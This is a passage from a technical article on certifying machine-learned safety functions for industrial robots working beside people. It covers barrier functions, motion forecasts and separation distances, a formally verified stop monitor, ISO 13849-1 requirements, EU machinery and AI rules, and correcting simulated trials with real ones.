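where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. In the simplest case α(h) is a constant a times h, and the inequality says that the gap may close no faster than a · (d − d_min). With d_min = 0.20 m and a = 2 per second, the limit is 1.0 m/s at a gap of 0.70 m, 0.2 m/s at 0.30 m, and zero at 0.20 m.

In theory, the gap never falls below the minimum, but *Control Barrier Functions* (2019) notes that noise and modelling errors can still push a system out of its safe set. The arm may also be unable to retreat as fast as the constraint requires. If a hand approaches at 1.6 m/s from 0.30 m away, the arm would have to retreat at 1.4 m/s.

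The basic inequality looks only at the present. Busellato, Cunico and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Aware-Predictive Control Barrier Functions*, add a forecast of the hand's position over the next second and widen the gap when the forecast is uncertain:

h(τ) = d_min + σ̄(τ) − d(τ)

Here τ is a moment within that second and σ̄ is the forecast's spread along the line between arm and hand, multiplied by a weight γ and capped at d_min. The required gap never falls below d_min, however confident the forecast. With d_min = 0.20 m, it would range from 0.20 m for a confident forecast to 0.40 m for a very uncertain one.

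The controller applies the inequality to both the measured and the forecast positions of the hand. Both versions contain slack, which lets the controller violate them for a penalty, because otherwise there might be no permissible command. For the forecast positions, the penalty falls slightly as uncertainty grows, from 100 to 95 at the best-performing setting. Because of the slack, the method doesn't guarantee the minimum gap.

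Busellato and colleagues first tested the controller with a wooden hand that a second robot jerked upwards at up to 1.0 m/s, in five runs per method. They then did three runs in which a person made similar movements during a handover.

| Controller | Violations, wooden hand | Time, wooden hand | Violations, person | Time, person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain barrier function | 43.0 | 5.9 s | 94.3 | 5.8 s |
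| With a forecast | 13.3 | 6.7 s | 34.3 | 5.7 s |
| With a forecast and its uncertainty | 0.2 | 5.9 s | 2 | 5.3 s |

*(Averages per run. A violation is a moment when the gap is more than 10 mm too small.)*

The counts probably refer to control steps, since a six-second run could hardly contain 94 separate intrusions. With a person, the average of 2 violations has a standard deviation of 3.5, which fits two runs with no violations and one with six.

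Most of the last improvement came from the wider margin. Without it, the full method had 7.0 violations per run with the wooden hand. Nobody tested a margin that was always wider, so we can't tell from the experiment how much the uncertainty estimate contributed. The setting a = 125 per second may also have worsened the plain version's results, because it allows an approach at 1.0 m/s until the gap is within 8 mm of the minimum, while the arm in the loading cell needs 0.15 m to brake from that speed.

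The recordings used to train the forecaster raise a problem for shields too, because shields assume limits on sensor error and hand speed. The hands moved at 0.17 m/s on average, but the highest recorded speed was 7.4 m/s and the highest acceleration was about 26 times that of gravity. Those peaks are probably tracking errors, which may have exceeded the assumed limit on sensor error, but if the movements were real, the hand exceeded the assumed top speed.

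### What a forecast does to the distance

In the loading cell, the protective separation distance of 1.09 m includes 0.64 m for the worker's approach while the arm reacts and stops. If a forecast could bound that approach at 0.25 m, the distance would fall to 0.70 m. But computing the forecast takes time, and the 66 ms delay of the camera-based system from Thumm and colleagues adds back 0.17 m, of which 0.11 m is human travel and 0.07 m is robot travel (each figure is rounded separately).

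| Basis for the distance | Separation distance |
|---|---|
| Worst-case approach | 1.09 m |
| Forecast, no delay | 0.70 m |
| Forecast after 66 ms | 0.87 m |
| Forecast after 195 ms | 1.21 m |

The break-even point is 0.15 s, and a forecast that takes longer makes the distance greater than with no forecast, however accurate it is. The 195 ms in the last row is the computing time of ProbHMI, the flow-based forecaster. Engineers also have to allow for the slowest forecast, because the delay may occur during a hazardous reach.

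Heavier computation also slows the control loop in mobile robots. In the trials of *How Human Motion Prediction Quality Shapes Social Robot Navigation Performance* (2026), the loop ran 50 times a second with simple predictors, 20 times with a learned predictor and 8 times with the most computationally demanding planner.

### Adding caution or shrinking the margin

A forecast that can only make the robot more careful can't weaken the certified stop. The safety controller still enforces the 1.09 m distance at full speed, and a wrong forecast slows the work. This holds only if the forecaster cannot raise the speed limit and the safety controller never waits for a forecast.

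Such a forecast can still make the robot more productive. If it predicts that the worker will come within 0.75 m, the arm can slow to 0.5 m/s in advance. This reduces the required distance to 0.69 m, so the arm keeps working. At full speed, it would have triggered a protective stop. If the forecast is wrong, the arm has only slowed down unnecessarily.

Other systems use predictions to choose tasks or warn people. *On Using Neural Networks to Learn Safety Speed Reduction in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) predicts how much the safety rules will slow the robot, with the aim of letting the robot choose a task that the person won't interrupt. *Collaborative Conversation in Safe Multimodal Human-Robot Collaboration* (2024) describes a simulator that warns the operator of a coming slowdown so that they can move aside, though the speed limit applies whether or not they move.

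A forecast that shrinks the margin becomes part of the safety function. Suppose the controller in the loading cell relies on the 0.25 m bound and lets the arm run at full speed when the worker's hand is 0.70 m away. A part falls, and the worker lunges under the arm at 1.6 m/s. Even with perfect sensors and no computing delay, the hand meets the arm 0.29 s later, while the arm is still moving at about 0.36 m/s. If the controller had kept the full 1.09 m separation, the arm would have stopped before the hand reached it.

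Thumm and colleagues replaced the worst-case human space in SARA shield with calibrated prediction sets. Each stopping path in the inductive safety proof is then safe only if the person stays inside the predicted set, so the guarantee becomes a rate of failures per hour. The cameras, the forecaster and the computer running it each contribute to that rate.

A missing forecast is easier to handle than a wrong one. If the forecasting software fails while the worker is 0.75 m away, the gap is already too small for the worst-case rule, but the shield can still follow its last stored stopping path, which it verified against a forecast covering the whole stop.

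Fixed settings learned from data are an intermediate case. Bajrami and colleagues derived smaller protective fields from recordings of operators, and people review these proposed fields in the risk assessment before use. Once adopted, a smaller field is part of the safety function, but it stays fixed and an engineer can check it in advance.

### Trials with and without forecasts

Few studies have measured what happens when a robot acts on forecasts beside a real person. In *Experimental Evaluation of Human Motion Prediction* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2020), an industrial arm fetched computer parts while a person made four kinds of reaching movement nearby. The researchers told the person not to respond to the robot. They ran 80 trials without forecasts and 80 with each of four forecasting models.

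| Forecasts | Prediction error | Average closest distance | Efficiency score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.255 m | 0.659 |
| Neural network, adapting to the person | 0.121 m | 0.560 m | 0.547 |
| Linear model, adapting | 0.145 m | 0.558 m | 0.574 |
| Neural network, fixed | 0.230 m | 0.549 m | 0.398 |
| Linear model, fixed | 0.468 m | 0.921 m | 0.354 |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that forecasting improved both safety and efficiency, but every model lowered their efficiency score, which is higher when the robot stays closer to its target. The better forecasts lowered it less, though the most accurate model still lowered it by 17%.

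The least accurate model kept the robot furthest from the person because its errors made the robot avoid places where nobody was going. A trial that measured safety only by distance would rank this model best. Trials therefore have to report task time as well as distance, and preferably also how often the person reached a moving arm.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to forecasting, because the robot without forecasts came closer than the 0.3 m the researchers considered safe. *Spatio-Temporal Avoidance of Predicted Occupancy in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Flowers, Faroni and colleagues, 2023) avoided this problem by using the same speed-and-separation controller in every test. Its planner, STAP, predicts when each part of the workspace will be occupied and looks for the fastest route through the gaps. It also estimates how much the safety controller will slow the arm along the way.

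STAP's faster version took 47% less time on average than the other planners, one of which reacted to the person's current position and two of which used predictions more crudely. The tests covered three tasks, with one robot both real and simulated and another in simulation. The robot also stayed further from the person in nearly all tests. The separate controller enforced the limits throughout, so a bad prediction could delay the robot but could not disable those limits.

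The saving may be smaller where the safety controller assumes stronger braking. Here it assumed that the arm could brake at only 0.1 m/s², compared with 3.3 m/s² in the loading cell, so it slowed the robot severely near people, which made detours unusually worthwhile. Planning took about 30 seconds, so the method suits work that follows the same pattern every cycle. When a worker departs from the pattern, Flowers and colleagues suggest switching to a planner that reacts to the worker's current position.

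False alarms take up little working time, but they greatly outnumber real reaches under the arm. If a forecaster wrongly predicted a reach in 5% of loading cycles, the arm would stop needlessly 6 times an hour. At 5 seconds per stop, that is 30 seconds an hour, or less than 1% of working time. Real reaches happen 0.12 times an hour, so there would be about 50 false alarms for each one. Workers who see the arm stop needlessly that often may want the forecaster switched off. Slowing the arm instead of stopping it would waste less time per false alarm and be less noticeable.

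### Proving that the monitor decides correctly

Even a simple controller can contain programming errors. *LeanSafeHRC* (Rashid, 2026) addresses these with a safety monitor written in Lean 4, a language that can both run code and check proofs about it. There is no separate implementation that could differ from the verified one.

The monitor receives the distance between person and robot, the robot's speed and mode, the contact force, an emergency signal and whether a person is present. It compares the measurements with fixed thresholds, assigns one of four risk levels and selects an action.

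| Risk level | Selected action | Also permitted |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Continue | Any stronger action |
| Warning | Reduce speed | Either kind of stop |
| Danger | Protective stop | Emergency stop |
| Emergency | Emergency stop | Nothing else |

The proofs establish that, for every combination of inputs and thresholds, the monitor never selects a forbidden action, that it lets the robot continue unhindered only when the risk level is "safe", and that it always selects the mildest permitted action. Rashid also ran seven scenarios. In one, excessive force triggered a protective stop even though the distance was safe.

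The proofs take the sensed values as given. If a frozen camera keeps reporting that the worker is 1.5 m away, the monitor lets the arm continue and the theorems still hold. The same would happen if the distance came from a wrong forecast. The engineer also chooses the thresholds, so the proofs would still hold with a stopping distance of 0.70 m in a cell that needs 1.09 m.

The monitor checks each moment separately, so it can't detect a reading that hasn't changed for two seconds or a hand approaching unusually fast. It also ranks stopping as more cautious than continuing, which is wrong if the arm stops while pressing a hand against the bench. Rashid has not yet connected the monitor to live sensors or a physical robot, and lists prediction and monitoring over time as future work.

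## The evidence needed to certify such a system

The most direct evidence that a protective stop works is a long record without dangerous failures. If dangerous failures occur at a constant rate λ per hour, the probability of none in n hours is e^(−λn). Setting that probability to 5% gives λ ≈ 3/n, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after n hours without a failure (the "rule of three"). To show a rate below 10⁻⁶ per hour, the upper limit for PL d, one robot would have to run for 3 million hours, or about 342 years, without a dangerous failure.

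A fleet is quicker, since a thousand loading cells that each run 2,000 hours a year would collect 3 million hours in 18 months if they all ran the same software. If the developer retrains the forecaster every three months, each version collects only 500,000 hours, and the lowest upper bound it can establish on the dangerous failure rate is 6 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. A single dangerous failure raises the requirement from 3 million to 4.7 million hours. Failures may also go unnoticed, because a stop that would have come too late to protect someone may leave no trace if nobody was near the arm.

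Most of those hours are uneventful. The worker reaches under the arm 0.12 times an hour, so 3 million hours contain about 360,000 such reaches. Staging them with a dummy hand, one every 30 seconds, would take 3,000 hours, or about four months of nonstop testing. A laboratory could do this, but the result would cover only this hazard, and a dummy makes only the movements that engineers give it.

### What ISO 13849-1 requires besides a number

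Manufacturers of ordinary safety equipment calculate PFH_D from the failure rates of the parts and the way the parts are connected, so they don't have to wait 342 years. For most designs, ISO 13849-1 lets them assume a mean time to dangerous failure of at most 100 years per channel, where a channel is one chain from sensor to brake. A single channel at that limit fails dangerously 1/(100 × 8,760) = 1.14 × 10⁻⁶ times an hour, slightly too often for PL d. To reach PL d, designers must add automatic tests or a second channel.

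The standard also has requirements that can't be expressed as a failure rate. The table compares how a conventional stop and a learned forecaster could meet them.

| Requirement | Laser scanner and relays | Learned forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture: how the design copes with a fault | Two relays in series, either of which can cut the power | Two networks, which may make the same mistake |
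| Diagnostic coverage: the share of dangerous failures that automatic tests detect | A test pulse reveals a stuck relay | A wrong forecast can look perfectly plausible |
| Common-cause failures: one cause that disables both channels | Separate cables and different components | Both networks may have learned from the same recordings |
| Systematic faults: design errors that recur under the same conditions | Engineers specify, review and test each function | Nobody can read the network's rule for recognising a crouching worker |

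Suppose two networks each miss one in 1,000 reaches under the robot's arm. If they miss independently, both miss the same reach one time in a million. If a tenth of each network's misses come from a gap in their shared training data, both miss about one reach in 10,000, so adding the second network reduces missed reaches by a factor of ten instead of a thousand.

Diagnostic coverage is an even harder requirement to meet. Coverage below 60% earns no credit under ISO 13849-1. In the camera-based system from Thumm and colleagues, the two monitors for unusual inputs detected 2 of 436 failed forecasts, which would be a coverage of about 0.5%.

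Systematic faults raise a more basic difficulty because PFH_D describes random hardware failures, such as a relay wearing out. The standard requires a development process that avoids design errors, and assigns them no failure rate. A forecaster trained on data with no crouching may fail every time a worker crouches, which makes this gap in the data more like a design error than a worn relay. The estimate by Thumm and colleagues, just under the PL d limit, puts a rate on failures of this kind, which is useful but doesn't replace the process requirements.

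Hodge and colleagues explain that engineers designed traditional functional-safety standards around deterministic software, with operating limits fixed in advance. In *Collaborative AI Needs Stronger Assurances Driven by Risks*, Adigun, Camilli and colleagues (2021) found that the robot standards of the time did not specifically describe how to deal with machine learning.

ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report on functional safety and AI, sorts AI technology into three classes. Engineers can assess Class I with existing safety standards, while Class II needs additional methods. For Class III, nobody has yet identified sufficient methods.

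The report also considers the AI's role. In the loading cell, a forecaster that shortens the separation distance would have the most demanding role, because it makes decisions inside the safety function. A scenario generator influences the safety function only indirectly, through the design. A forecaster that can only slow the arm, and can't interfere with the certified stop, needs the least scrutiny. One remedy in the report is a conventional component that supervises the AI and keeps its output within safe limits, much as a safety shield does. TR 5469 is only guidance, so nobody can certify a product against it. ISO and IEC have since worked on a technical specification, TS 22440, to turn the guidance into requirements.

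Humanoid robots need further rules. A protective stop normally relies on the robot staying in place without power, but a humanoid that loses power may fall on the worker. ISO has begun developing a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that have to balance actively.

### Machine-learned safety functions in EU law

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), will replace the 2006 Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. Its definition of a safety component includes software. A forecaster that shortens the separation distance clearly performs a safety function under the regulation, but one that can only slow the arm, while a certified stop maintains the full distance, probably doesn't.

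Manufacturers of most machinery can assess their own products. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, a summary of the law, lists six categories that an independent body must assess. Two of them, as quoted in IBF Solutions' *Joint industry statement on MR requirements*, cover safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to ensure safety functions, and machinery with such systems built in.

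The law doesn't define "self-evolving". Cristal Standards (2025), an industry blog, raises the question of whether the term covers only systems that keep learning after delivery or also models that learned during development and no longer change. Most of the forecasters tested in the research are of the second kind. A frozen model is easier to certify, because a test result stays valid for as long as the model and its surroundings stay the same. But freezing a model doesn't fix gaps in its training, such as a lack of data on crouching workers, so the case for an independent check holds whether or not the model still learns.

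Industry associations also complained that the meaning was unsettled, and asked for a delay of at least 24 months for the AI provisions. The European Trade Union Confederation opposed the delay. By March 2026, the associations had dropped the request without giving a reason.

Whether "self-evolving" includes frozen models also affects how the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, applies. Under the Act, an AI safety component in a machine counts as high-risk only if the machine needs third-party assessment. If the term excludes frozen models, a manufacturer could use one in a protective stop without that assessment, and the Act's high-risk requirements would not apply. The general safety requirements for machinery would still apply.

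Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, often called the Digital Omnibus on AI, also changed how the AI Act applies to machinery. The AI Act still determines which systems are high-risk, but its detailed requirements no longer apply to machinery directly. Instead, the European Commission must add requirements to the Machinery Regulation that reflect the AI Act's rules on areas such as risk management, training data, human oversight, accuracy, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents.

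| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | The Digital Omnibus enters into force |
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation applies, including third-party assessment of "self-evolving" safety functions |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules apply to the uses listed in the AI Act's Annex III, such as recruitment |
| 2 August 2028 | Deadline for the new AI requirements for machinery to apply |

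For up to 18 months, independent bodies will have to assess learned safety functions without AI-specific requirements in the Machinery Regulation. In the meantime, manufacturers may use harmonised standards written for the AI Act, and authorities will presume that systems which meet them comply. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), from the French occupational-safety body EUROGIP, says the aim is to reorganise the obligations without removing them. It notes that the general requirements still apply, but that no harmonised standards on AI exist yet under the Machinery Regulation.

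Ståhl and Romani (2026), two trade union officials, argue in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* that standards can't create protections that the law doesn't guarantee. They imagine a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a worker stepping out from behind boxes. The emergency brake doesn't engage, and no record shows whether the sensors or the training data were at fault. Logging is among the AI Act requirements that the Commission has yet to carry over. Until it does, a manufacturer could sell such a forklift without AI-specific logs, unless the general rules already require them.

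Ståhl and Romani also worry that lawmakers could narrow the term "safety component" further. Under the AI Act's new definition, a component fulfils a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to health and safety. The definition could cover a forecaster that only slows the arm, if the manufacturer sells it as protection against collisions. The same software might not be covered if it is sold as a way to avoid unnecessary stops.

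Retraining after sale can have legal consequences too. A digital change that the manufacturer didn't plan counts as a substantial modification if it creates a hazard or increases a risk that requires new protective measures. An integrator who retrained the forecaster on data from the cell's own workers would have to check whether the retraining qualified.

### Correcting simulated trials with real ones

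Real trials are slow and simulated ones can be wrong. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, combine them by repeating each real trial in simulation. The differences show how far the simulator is off, and the method uses them to correct a much larger set of simulations. In its simplest form, the estimate of the real success rate is

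(1/N) Σ_j f_j + (1/n) Σ_i (Y_i − f_i)

The first term is the average result of N simulations. The second is the average difference between the real result Y_i and the simulated result f_i in n paired trials.

Suppose an engineer locks the robot arm in the loading cell and stages 50 reaches under it. A trial succeeds if the forecaster predicts the reach at least 0.4 s before the hand arrives.

| Trials | Successes | Success rate |
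|---|---|---|
| 50 real reaches | 42 | 84% |
| The same 50 reaches in simulation | 46 | 92% |
| 1,000 other simulated reaches | 900 | 90% |

The simulator's estimate was 8 percentage points too high on the paired reaches, so the corrected estimate is 90% − 8% = 82%. This is slightly lower than the 84% from the real trials because the 50 staged reaches were a little easier than average, at least in simulation.

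The simulations help more when the simulated and real outcomes agree in more of the individual pairs. If the simulator was wrong in only four pairs, the standard error of the corrected estimate is 4.0 percentage points. With the 50 real trials alone it would be 5.2 points, so the simulations reduce the error about as much as 36 more real trials would. If the simulator had been wrong in seven pairs, too optimistic in six and too pessimistic in one, the standard error would be 5.2 points, no better than with the real trials alone.

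Badithela and colleagues tested the method on a real arm that picked up and moved objects, mostly toy kitchen items. For a diffusion policy, real and simulated scores correlated at 0.72. Adding 700 simulations to 60 paired trials narrowed the 90% confidence interval from 0.187 to 0.16, on a scale from 0 to 1. They estimate that real trials alone would have needed over 25% more hardware effort to do as well. For the VLA policy π0, the correlation was 0.59 and the saving just over 20%.

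With π0's most difficult starting position excluded, the policy did well with most objects and the simulator could no longer predict which attempts would go worse. The correlation fell to about −0.05, and the simulations brought no benefit. A good protective stop would cause the same difficulty because it rarely fails, leaving little variation for a simulator to predict.

More simulation can't make up for too few real trials, because the uncertainty in the correction remains. With π0, the gains levelled off after about 500 simulations. The guarantee also requires the real trials to be a random sample of the situations under test. An engineer who stages 50 convenient reaches and simulates 1,000 awkward ones can't rely on the guarantee. Badithela and colleagues met the sampling requirement only approximately, because they took their extra simulated objects from an online library.

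The rule of three applies again to rare failures. If simulation and reality agree in all 60 pairs, they could still disagree in up to 5% of cases, at 95% confidence. The method can make an estimate of the average success rate more precise, but it can't support a claim that the failure rate is one in a million without an enormous number of real trials.

Badithela and colleagues suggest trying the method with video world models. The method would suit a model like Veo, which ranked policies well but underestimated their success rates. The Digital Omnibus may make real trials easier, because it lets EU member states allow real-world testing of high-risk AI in machinery before sale, under safeguards.

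### What a safety case must argue about a simulator

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use and environment. Adigun and colleagues derive such arguments from a model of the risks and test them in simulation. In their example, a vision network detects an operator's hands beside a conveyor belt, and a search algorithm varies the surroundings until the robot gets too close to the operator. The search found a violation when the belt speed rose from 0.1 to 0.5 m/s. An integrator could respond by retraining the network or limiting the belt speed.

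A simulator doesn't have to be very accurate to find such flaws. Hodge and colleagues cite work in which even a low-fidelity simulation revealed bugs in a robot's navigation, and an engineer can confirm a suspected flaw on the real machine. Using simulation to argue that a flaw is absent is much more demanding, because every relevant part of the simulator then has to be right. For the loading cell, the argument would need at least these claims:

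| Claim | Evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The simulated arm stops like the real one | Stopping distances measured at different speeds, loads and temperatures | The real arm needs 0.4 s when warm, and the simulated arm always needs 0.3 s |
| The simulated sensors have the same blind spots | Recordings with glare, hidden hands and frozen images | The simulator gives the controller the exact position of the hand |
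| The simulated workers move like real ones | Staged reaches by several people, including very fast ones | No simulated hand ever moves faster than 1.0 m/s |
| The tests include the important hazards | Separate lists from analysts, workers and accident reports | Nobody listed a dropped part |
| The simulator isn't too optimistic about any hazard | Paired trials for each hazard | The real arm touches a dummy hand that the simulated arm avoided |

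The last claim needs a separate check for each hazard, because a simulator can predict 99.9% of cycles correctly and still be wrong every time a worker reaches under the robot's arm.

Engineers can never finish the list of hazards. ISO 21448, a standard for road vehicles, deals with hazards that arise even though nothing has broken, as is also the case when a forecast is wrong. According to Hodge and colleagues, the standard divides scenarios by whether engineers know about them and whether they are safe. Engineers have to test the known dangerous scenarios, search for unknown ones, and then argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. ISO/PAS 8800, a companion document on AI in road vehicles, calls for artificial edge cases to expose gaps in the data and the model, but does not specify how to produce and check them.

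Generated scenarios can therefore provide modest support for a safety case. Each new hazard they reveal moves from the unknown group to the known one. If the generator stops finding new hazards, few may remain, or it may have reached the limits of its training data. A search by a different method, or by people who do the job, helps to distinguish between these explanations.

### What researchers have tested so far

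Khan and colleagues reviewed 103 studies after a literature search in mid-2025. Only 24 tested a physical robot, while 55 reported simulation results and 24 proposed a framework without any quantitative test. Elsewhere in the review, they say that 79 studies relied mainly on simulation, but that figure appears to include the 24 frameworks.

The physical experiments typically had 10 to 20 participants. If all 24 experiments had 20 participants who each spent an hour beside the robot, they would total 480 hours. Even if no dangerous failure occurred in that time, the upper bound on the failure rate would be about 6 × 10⁻³ per hour, more than 6,000 times the PL d limit. Such experiments can show that an idea works, but they are far too small to show that injuries are rare.

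Khan and colleagues report a 25–40% reduction in predicted collisions, a 40% reduction in contact force and reactions 250 ms faster than those of a conventional safety stop. None of these figures is an injury rate. The gain in reaction time also depends on which safety stop is used for comparison. The safety system in the loading cell reacts in 100 ms, so another system could react 250 ms sooner only if it began before the worker's sudden movement.

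Some of the review's figures are hard to trace. It attributes a 32% reduction in near misses to one study, but the reference it gives is the same one it cites for the systematic review reporting guidelines. For the reduction in contact force, it cites a work that it elsewhere describes as a survey of human-robot interaction in manufacturing. Readers should find the original experiments before using either number in a safety case.

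The review by Khan and colleagues provides evidence that forecasts can help a robot slow down or change course earlier in simulations and small laboratory trials. This is narrower than their conclusion that generative models make robot safety proactive rather than reactive. Conventional safety engineering was already proactive in that engineers assess hazards before a cell opens, and the separation distance allows for movements the worker hasn't made yet. The review also recommends keeping deterministic controllers to enforce the hard limits, so the final protection would work much as it does now.

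### Certified products and factory use

Khan and colleagues also report that nobody had formally validated and certified a safety system driven by generative AI. None of the newer studies described here documents a certified product whose protective stop relies on a generative model, or a factory that depends on one to keep workers safe. The closest example of factory use comes from Bajrami and colleagues, who derived smaller protective fields for two working cells without using a generative model.

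Generative models may be in use in factories without appearing in any certificate. An integrator can use a language model to suggest hazards, or a forecaster to slow the arm early, and certify only the conventional stop. A certificate for such a cell would provide no evidence of how good the forecasts are.

Better evidence could come from machines already in use. The AI requirements due by August 2028 must cover monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. EU member states have to supply data every five years on the machinery categories that need special assessment, and the Commission considers known accidents and serious "close calls" when it revises those categories. To estimate a failure rate, however, manufacturers would have to record the hours that people spend near each robot and the robot's software version during those hours. Without the hours, the reports would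 have the same weakness as the Ohio injury claims.
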